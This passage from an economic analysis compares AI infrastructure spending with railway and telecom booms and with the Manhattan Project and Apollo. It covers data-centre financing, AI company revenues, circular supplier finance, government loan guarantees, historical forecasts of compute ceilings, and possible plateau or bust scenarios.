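2. In October 2025 their joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors. The project's assets are worth about $30 billion.
3. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus under five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029 and ending in 2049, when the bonds fall due. The rent pays the bondholders.
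4. Whenever a lease comes up for renewal, Meta may give up some or all of the campus. The venture then offers that part for sale, and if it fetches less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This promise is a residual value guarantee.

The owners have only $3 billion of equity in $30 billion of assets. A 5 percent fall in the value of the assets would eliminate half of that equity, and a 10 percent fall would eliminate all of it. Meta as a whole relies much less on debt, which makes up about 25 percent of its capital by book value. A 10 percent fall in the value of all its assets would reduce shareholders' equity by only about 13 percent.

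A fall in Hyperion's value would do little immediate harm while Meta kept paying rent. Trouble would come if Meta left at a renewal date. Suppose, using hypothetical amounts, that Meta decides to leave in 2033, when the venture still owes $24 billion and the agreed minimum is also $24 billion. If the campus sells for $18 billion, Meta pays the missing $6 billion, the bondholders are repaid in full, and the owners get nothing.

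Meta has therefore kept much of the risk that nobody will want the campus, and the bondholders are safe only if it can pay what it owes under the guarantee. Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for AI was weak, so that payment could come due in a bad year for the rest of its business.

The bonds pay 6.58 percent, at least 1 percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion of interest by 2049. In return, Meta keeps both the later rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will eventually have to pay one or the other. The rating agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, $660 billion of which was off their balance sheets.

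The $30 billion probably does not include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 2-gigawatt campus needs about $26 billion of buildings and power equipment and another $56 billion of computing equipment. He says hyperscalers tend to buy the computing equipment with their own money and use outsiders' money for the buildings. That suits lenders, who want assets that last, although a building designed for AI chips may be worth little if nobody wants to put chips in it.

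Like the telecom bondholders, Hyperion's investors cannot demand their money back early. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that deals of this kind have delayed when many builders will have to refinance. Some of the industry's other loans are less well matched, because the chips lose value faster than their leases run out.

### Whether customers pay

OpenAI fits the science argument fairly well. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. By August 2026, its revenue run rate, an informal measure that scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, had roughly doubled from the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

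By the end of November, OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was about $50 billion, but it had not grown for two months and was about 20 percent below the company's plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. It has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that pace, but it is struggling to raise another $20 billion even after lowering its share price. Its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, which is more than a quarter's revenue at the current run rate (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

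Anthropic, its main rival, does not fit the science argument. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than twelve times that of a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue, so customers' payments covered nearly all of its costs, including research. Dina (2026) adds in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company made a profit on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs.

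Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and the company has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and another $381 billion by the end of 2030. The $381 billion averages about $117 billion a year, well above the current run rate. Under some of the contracts, Anthropic must pay even for computing it does not use. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

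The cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, are profitable. In the third quarter Amazon's earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion and Google's $11.1 billion, both more than a third of revenue. The combined revenue of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google units was 56 percent higher than a year earlier. Adding these sales to those of OpenAI and Anthropic would count some dollars twice, because the AI companies spend much of their revenue on cloud computing.

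The most useful comparison is between AI revenue and the cost of the data centres that generate it. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They also estimate that this revenue must grow by 64 percent a year to cover the cost of the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years.

In other words, for every $100 of yearly cost today, revenue is $143. Growth of 64 percent a year would multiply that by about 2.7 over two years:

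$143 × 1.64 × 1.64 ≈ $385

If revenue has to match the cost of the new data centres exactly, the amount it must cover will almost quadruple, from $100 to $385. Revenue growing at 56 percent a year, the rate of the three cloud units, would cover about 90 percent of that amount, while growth of 40 percent a year would cover only 73 percent.

A growth rate of 64 percent seems possible, since AI is probably growing faster than the cloud units' older business of storing files and hosting websites. Builders can also cancel orders for undelivered chips, which would spare them some losses but would mean that the fall in investment had begun.

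Some of today's revenue is also less secure than it looks. OpenAI pays its computing bills partly with investors' money, so part of its suppliers' revenue comes from people betting on AI rather than using it. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in written evidence to a Senate committee (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*) that AI companies sell their models below cost and that some customers doubt the models' value even at those prices. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and one of its executives then complained that the money was not producing useful features.

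Still, the data centres now running pay their way, and so does Anthropic, but OpenAI does not. Nobody knows yet whether the data centres under construction will. On this evidence, AI spending is much more like an infrastructure boom than like Apollo. The first three premises of the boom argument are well supported. The last premise, that builders will overbuild, is a forecast, and whether it proves right depends largely on revenue over the next two years.

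### What the builders must believe

Wachter and Wachter approach the problem from the other side and ask what would have to be true of AI for companies' spending to make sense. In the basic version of their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar is expected to earn just enough to cover its required return and its wear. This gives the best amount of capital for the AI sector:

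capital = z × (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1 / (1 − α))

Here z is the sector's productivity, α is capital's share of its output, r is the required return and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Ω is 1 if productivity is certain to stay the same, and higher if it might suddenly jump. When only z changes, the best amount of capital changes in the same proportion, so if companies are trying to install far more capital than before, they must think that z has risen.

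The five largest builders spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. Wachter and Wachter use a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and their own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. The increase is justified only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each of two years. The results range from 5 extra points of growth, with AI making up 8 percent of the economy, to 58 points, with AI making up 39 percent. Even the lowest result is far above the estimate they cite from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

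The method's weakness is that it assumes companies are investing the right amount. Applied to Britain in 1847, it would have implied that railways were about to become very productive, when their directors were building too many of them. Companies that are racing each other may also spend more than expected sales alone would justify. So the factor of 2.7 is poor evidence of what AI will do, and is more useful as a measure of how much AI has to improve for its builders to avoid losing money.

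### Where AI fits neither class

AI's builders depend far more than railway companies did on how long their equipment lasts. If the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus lasts three years instead of five, the campus must earn about 44 percent more each year, before running costs, to give investors a 10 percent return. That increase is about as large as the margin above 100 percent in Warren and Gildea's estimate of 143 percent. Most of that margin could disappear, but not all of it, because electricity and staff cost the same either way.

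Chips are also poor security for a loan because they have short lives. In the summer of 2026, large Wall Street firms proposed raising $500 billion for AI, and BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, urged everyone to "raise this money as fast as possible". IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) argues that lenders should not treat chips like a toll road, because a new design can quickly make older ones uncompetitive. Specialist computing companies have already borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to the business school Chicago Booth.

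AI also depends on very few buyers. A railway carried thousands of farmers and passengers, and most would still need it if one customer went bankrupt. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and about $22 billion from CoreWeave, a specialist data-centre company. These contracts total about $610 billion, roughly twelve times OpenAI's current run rate, but they run for several years. The Microsoft contract equals more than a third of the $677 billion in signed business Microsoft has yet to deliver, although OpenAI may have used or renegotiated part of it since 2025.

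When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on December 4, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent. Nvidia's fell 8 percent, partly because its chief executive had faced hostile questions in the Senate the day before.

Some suppliers also fund their customers' purchases, which critics call circular finance. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. AMD, another chip maker, agreed to let OpenAI acquire about 10 percent of its shares as part of a large chip order.

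Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and it owns a stake in its customer, but no money has come from anyone who uses AI. If the customer fails, the chip maker has lost the $3 billion it spent making the chips, and it also loses the repeat orders its investors expected.

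Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave could not sell before 2032. Chicago Booth describes this as the supplier guaranteeing the value of its own hardware, which makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow. The bond investor PIMCO warns that such support can speed up building without proving future demand.

Lucent and Nortel did much the same for telecom start-ups, so the practice fits the boom class better than the science class. AI's suppliers are in a stronger position in one respect, because some of the customers they support are growing fast. But suppliers in the telecom boom also thought their customers' traffic was growing very fast.

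The builders' hopes are unusual too. A railway company that beat its rivals won the traffic between a few cities, whereas some people in AI think the first company to build a much more capable system could take a large share of the whole economy's profits. In November investors bought $81 billion of new shares in Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times the company's run rate. A few weeks later the shares were trading 45 percent higher.

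A prize like this can keep spending high even when revenue disappoints, much as fear of a German bomb sustained funding for the Manhattan Project. The prize can also disappear quickly if investors stop believing anyone will win it. OpenAI's recent trouble is a reason for doubt. Forlini reports that the company is losing ground to several rivals at once, and that Amazon has just released a free model that users like. If good models remain this easy to replace, AI may be very valuable to its users without making any one company rich enough to repay its investors.

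AI's main builders earn profits from other businesses, so they could stop building without going bankrupt. Stopping would be harder for OpenAI, Oracle and the specialist data-centre firms, which have less other income.

### What government backing would change

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that critics attacked the idea at once and Friar then said only that the private sector and government should each play their part. The idea has a precedent in the land and loans that Congress gave to the transcontinental railroads.

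When the government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower does not. The lender can then charge less interest, but that matters less for short-lived assets such as chips. If a guarantee lowered the required return on Van Nieuwerburgh's standard campus from 10 to 6 percent, the amount the campus must earn each year would fall by only about 14 percent. A guarantee would do more for companies such as OpenAI, which might get loans that no private lender would otherwise make.

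Guarantees would also largely avoid the limit that stopped Apollo. Under federal budget rules, Congress normally has to appropriate only the loss officials expect on a guaranteed loan, not the whole amount. If they expected to lose 5 percent, an appropriation of $34 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP, would support $680 billion of loans. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend this year. At an expected loss of 20 percent, the same appropriation would support $170 billion.

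The government is not an ideal backer at the moment, because it needs to borrow from the same lenders as AI companies. It is running a deficit of almost $2 trillion a year, and in the summer the interest rate on its 30-year bonds reached 5.31 percent, the highest since 2007. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by suggesting that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds, which compete with the government's own. Patterson and Mallaby agree that AI borrowing may push up interest rates slightly, but Mallaby blames the deficit for most of the rise.

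Many states already support data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites research showing that these exemptions influence where companies build. Myers West told the senators that a bailout of the industry was "arguably already underway".

A national AI project like the one the congressional commission proposed in 2024 would work differently, because Congress would have to appropriate the full cost. At NASA's peak share of GDP, the project would receive about $270 billion a year. If companies kept up their own spending, this would add a good deal to the total. If the government instead took over the leading AI companies and stopped selling their products, it would replace their growing income with annual requests to Congress. The limits on big science would then apply unless politicians funded the project as defence.

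Loan guarantees would raise the ceiling on AI spending without making AI much more like Apollo, because private companies would still make the decisions about building. Private lenders normally stop a boom when they begin to doubt that borrowers can repay, but lenders with a government guarantee have little reason to check. Building could therefore continue for longer after revenue had fallen short, and taxpayers would bear much of the eventual loss.

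## What each class predicts for AI compute

Several well-known AI forecasts base their spending limits on the Manhattan Project, Apollo or the railways. These limits range from $20 billion to more than $1 trillion, largely because some apply to the cost of training one model and others to a whole industry's yearly spending.

### Where the forecasters got their ceilings

The limits Carey proposed in 2018 apply to a single experiment. Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program whose computing probably cost about $10 million. At the growth rate of the time, one experiment would have reached the company limit of $20 billion by 2022 or early 2023, and the government limit of $200 billion a little over a year later. As precedents, Carey used the overstated Manhattan Project figure and a figure of $4.5 billion for NASA's spending in 1966, which was actually $5.9 billion.

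In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drafted a long report on when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that the forecast rests on the cost of training a single model. Her ceiling took three steps:

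1. The Manhattan Project and Apollo suggest that a government can spend about 0.75 percent of GDP a year for four years.
2. Transformative AI would be worth more than either, so a government might spend 1 percent a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in all.
3. The final training run would take about a fifth of that money, and experiments, staff and other costs would take the rest.

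The final run could therefore cost 1 percent of a year's GDP, or about $340 billion today. This looks like Carey's limit, but the project around the run would cost five times as much. The 0.75 percent in the first step roughly matches NASA's whole budget in its best-funded years, but is well above the 0.4 to 0.5 percent at which the Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double about every two years after that, reaching the ceiling in the early 2040s.

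In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest cluster (a set of chips that can work together on one training run) would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2030. He expected world investment in AI to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $1 trillion in 2027 and $8 trillion in 2030.

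Aschenbrenner used both classes to argue that AI spending of $1 trillion a year, or 3 percent of US GDP, had precedents. He put the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP, which he called "surprisingly small!" He estimated telecom investment from 1996 to 2001 at nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars. That is about right, since Brogan's figures for those years add up to $513 billion before adjusting for inflation. His figure for British railway investment from 1841 to 1850, 40 percent of a year's GDP, is probably too high. Odlyzko's yearly shares add up to 29 percent for 1843 to 1850, and 1841 and 1842 are very unlikely to have added the other 11 points, since investment in 1843 was only 1 percent of GDP.

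None of these cases supports the $8 trillion figure. It would be about a fifth of American GDP in 2030, and the only precedents on Aschenbrenner's list that reach such a share of GDP in a single year are wartime borrowing and China's total investment across all sectors.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concerns the industry, but it sets no fixed ceiling. It estimates that AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, partly because they have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that once they use most of those chips, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI capex every year, which is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Capex would actually have to triple each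 year if chips become 30 percent more cost-effective annually, as Epoch AI assumes.

### How the ceilings have held up

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the industry was too low. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's total at about $1 trillion, which is twice his figure for 2026 and a level he didn't expect until 2027.

His forecast for the largest cluster has been more accurate. For 2026 he expected about a gigawatt of power and computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips, or a million H100-equivalents. The largest AI data centre is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its owner was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents this year. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is growth of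 3.3 times a year, close to the 3.2 Aschenbrenner had assumed.

The cost of Colossus 2 has to be inferred. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, Colossus 2's 1.4 million would need about 1.6 gigawatts and cost about $64 billion, at $41 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips need less power, so the true cost is probably lower. That puts the cost of the largest cluster at no more than about 0.2 percent of a year's GDP.

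A single training run costs far less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates $500 million, which is half of what Cotra expected for 2025 and a fortieth of Carey's limit for a company. Some newer runs have probably cost more. But OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, including experiments and serving customers, and even that is only 0.15 percent of GDP.

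So the industry's spending has passed 1 percent of GDP without refuting Carey or Cotra, because no single run has come near their ceilings. Runs may never come near them, for a reason that has little to do with politics. A run occupies its cluster for only a few months. If the machines last five years and must return 10 percent, their capital charge is about 26 cents a year per dollar, and a 100-day run costs about 7 percent of their price:

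0.26 × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.07

A 100-day run costing $340 billion would therefore need a cluster worth nearly $5 trillion, or 14 percent of GDP. Even if a run with the same cost lasted a full year, it would need $1.3 trillion of machines. Investors would have to build far beyond any earlier infrastructure boom before a 100-day run cost 1 percent of GDP, so they would almost certainly reach a limit on the industry as a whole first.

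### Spending at each historical level

The table shows AI capex at five shares of GDP, assuming a GDP of $34 trillion and a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt. The dates start from hyperscaler capex of 2.5 percent of GDP, the annualized rate for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. That share is growing by a factor of 1.85 this year.

| Share of GDP | Where the figure comes from | Dollars a year | Gigawatts a year | Date reached |
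|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Manhattan Project, peak | $136 billion | 3 | About 2020 |
| 1% | Limit in early AI forecasts | $340 billion | 8 | Around the end of 2024 |
| 2.2% | US railroads, average | $750 billion | 18 | Mid-2026 |
| 3.6% | AI buildout, projected average | $1.2 trillion | 30 | Spring 2027 |
| 6% | US railroads, peak | $2.0 trillion | 50 | Early 2028 |

The first date means little because hyperscalers in 2020 were mostly buying ordinary servers and warehouses. The last date is more useful. At the present growth rate, AI spending would rise from the railroads' average to their peak in about a year and a half.

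Counting only AI investment in the United States delays that only slightly. Goldman Sachs estimates this investment at $581 billion this year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. At the same growth rate, it would reach 6 percent around the middle of 2028. A higher cost per gigawatt would have a larger effect on how much capacity the spending buys. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. At that price, 6 percent of GDP would pay for 41 gigawatts a year instead of 50.

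Goldman Sachs finds that its forecasts for AI spending fall well within the range of earlier buildouts, which it says peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP. Of the three private American booms, only the railroads reached or exceeded that range. Electric utilities peaked at about 0.9 percent and telecom at 1.2 percent, and AI spending has already passed both.

To return to the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent, the industry would have to cut today's spending by more than four-fifths. The science class is more useful for a national project. Berg and Ho calculated that NASA's peak share, equal to $244 billion a year when they wrote, would buy enough chips in three years for a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. They call this about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run, but their own figures give about 5,700 times.

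Berg and Ho's estimate of the power for a slightly larger project, 7.4 gigawatts, also looks too low. Three years of that budget, $732 billion, would pay for about 18 gigawatts at $41 billion per gigawatt. The gap seems to arise because they assume that chips doing 40 percent of their maximum work draw only 40 percent of their maximum power.

### A plateau

Stock analysts expect AI spending to level off below 6 percent of GDP. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast in which hyperscaler capex rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts this spending at roughly 3 percent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

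A long plateau in spending would be unusual. Neither the railways nor telecom had one, and the closest precedent is American electric utilities, which invested about the same amount every year from 1923 to 1930. Analysts may be forecasting flat spending mainly because that is easier to defend than picking the year of a crash. Goldman Sachs strategists think the consensus for 2027 is too low.

If spending grew only as fast as the economy and price-performance kept improving by its recent 49 percent a year, the computing power sold would double every 20 months. If price-performance improved by 30 percent a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, the computing power sold would grow only about 33 percent a year and double every 29 months instead of every nine.

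That is about three times slower than today. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an internet forum, similarly predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, it would take another 20 to 25 years to match the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT appeared.

Growth in the stock of working chips would slow more gently than growth in sales, because so much of the stock is new. The next table shows the stock along five paths, with its level at the end of 2026 set to 1. It assumes that chips last five years, that price-performance improves by 30 percent a year, and that annual sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold each year until now. Spending is in 2026 dollars, with 3 percent inflation taken out of the consensus.

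| End of year | 2.5-fold growth continues | Analyst consensus | Spending grows with GDP | Purchases halve in 2027 | Purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2029 | 16 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 39 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

By 2030, the consensus path has less than a fifth of the computing power the current trend would give. Most of the difference appears after 2027, so a plateau would be hard to notice in its first year.

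The plateau might not slow the leading AI companies for a while either, because they could keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's followed the consensus forecast, they would need roughly all of it by the end of 2028.

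Raw computing power also understates what the chips can do for customers. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

### A bust

There was little sign of a bust in the spring and summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, growing much faster than supply. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May. In August, every leading indicator that Goldman Sachs follows, from chip rental prices to Asian imports of chip-making equipment, was near the top of its range since 2022. But internet traffic was also growing quickly before the telecom bust.

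If purchases halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, the drop would cut investment by about 1.25 percent of GDP in one year, roughly the pace at which American housing investment fell between early 2006 and the end of 2008. It would be a disaster for chip makers and many of their lenders.

The stock of computing power would nevertheless grow by about 40 percent that year and triple by 2030. When the bust began, about 60 percent of computing power would be in chips less than a year old, so very little would wear out at first. The reduced budget would also buy better chips each year, though this improvement might slow if chip makers, with their sales halved, spent less on new designs. If performance per dollar stopped improving, the stock would still grow by about 80 percent by 2030, then shrink in 2031 when owners retired the huge purchases of 2026.

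Owners would have good reason to keep the chips running. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even very low rents would therefore cover its running costs, whether the original owner kept it or a new owner bought it cheaply out of bankruptcy.

Some contracts already provide for chips to change hands. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Broadcom must then cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The holders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and charge 8.5 percent interest,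 compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

In a default like this, the chips would survive, but Anthropic might lose the use of them. Companies such as Google, which have profits from other businesses, would be best placed to take them over. A bust could therefore leave plenty of computing power but fewer companies able to train leading models.

Training could go on for years even if nobody bought another chip. If chips last five years, about 95 percent of the existing stock would still be running after two years, 85 percent after three and 61 percent after four. If they last three years, about 64 percent would still be running after two years and none after three. Owners who could not afford replacements would probably keep their chips running longer.

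Training runs could even get larger for a time, because each uses so little of the total compute. The world had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which suggests around 50 million by the end of 2026. A twentieth of those, running for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations. That is more than 20 times what xAI used to train Grok 3, the largest known run as of mid-2025. The company doing this would need the chips in one place or closely linked sites, and would have to outbid customers who wanted them for everyday use.

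### Limits found in neither class

The financing that Epoch AI traced suggests that, for now, capital is not the main bottleneck in the AI buildout, although The Information says that capital, rather than computing power, is. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for a building plan that Anthropic had announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic is the most favourable case, and OpenAI is having a harder time, but a company with fast-growing revenue can evidently still borrow, though other things may stop it from building.

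Electricity is the most obvious limit. The United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year. If all the new data centres were built there and ran continuously, spending 3.6 percent of GDP would add demand equal to about 6 percent of that output every year, and spending 6 percent of GDP would add 10 percent. American generation grew by barely 5 percent in total in the decade before Aschenbrenner wrote.

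Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could solve this, and estimated that 100 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $100 billion. That is about 2% of the $4.1 trillion for the data centres they would supply, so builders can afford to pay far more than the usual price for power. But they still have to wait for the equipment. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that delivery times for the largest gas turbines have reached six years, and that manufacturers had sold all their output through 2027.

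Stanford MSE 435, a university course page, puts the growth of energy capacity at 15 percent a year and concludes that usable computing power can grow no faster. But OpenAI alone tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, which contradicts this conclusion. AI can grow faster than the grid while it uses a small share of electricity, and each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. The limit becomes serious as AI's share of electricity use rises.

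Chip factories are a similar problem. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most leading chips. Aschenbrenner calculated that his path would take about a quarter of its most advanced production in 2026, all of it in 2028, and four times the 2024 capacity in 2030. TSMC had taken five years to double its output. Memory is also getting more expensive and perhaps scarcer. It now accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

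Such shortages do not necessarily reduce spending. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* found that where AI construction strains American suppliers most, prices and imports have risen but capacity has not expanded broadly. AI capex could therefore reach 6 percent of GDP and still buy much less than 50 gigawatts a year. In a bust, the prices that shortages had pushed up would fall, making the bust milder for those still buying.

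Local opposition is different because money cannot always overcome it. Nineteenth-century towns begged for railway stations, but a data centre employs few people once it is built, and its neighbours may object to the noise or blame it for their electricity bills. When a council refuses permission, the developer usually goes elsewhere, so scattered refusals would slow building more than they reduced it. They would still matter, because sites with both permits and a large power connection are already scarce. Anthropic's partner is renting five sites from several developers partly so that it can build on all of them at once. A ban across a state with plenty of power would do more damage than many local refusals.

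Governments or rival companies could also agree to limit AI development. A cap on the size of training runs would directly affect very little spending, since a $500 million run is 0.05 percent of a year's AI investment. The indirect effect could be much larger, because some investors are paying for a chance to own the first far more capable system and might leave if an agreement ruled it out. Customers would still want today's models, so spending might then settle at the level ordinary revenue could support.

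An agreement to limit spending would have nearly the opposite effect. Companies could keep enlarging their training runs for several years with the chips they already had, just as they could after a bust. To stop runs from growing, an agreement would have to cover using existing chips as well as buying new ones.
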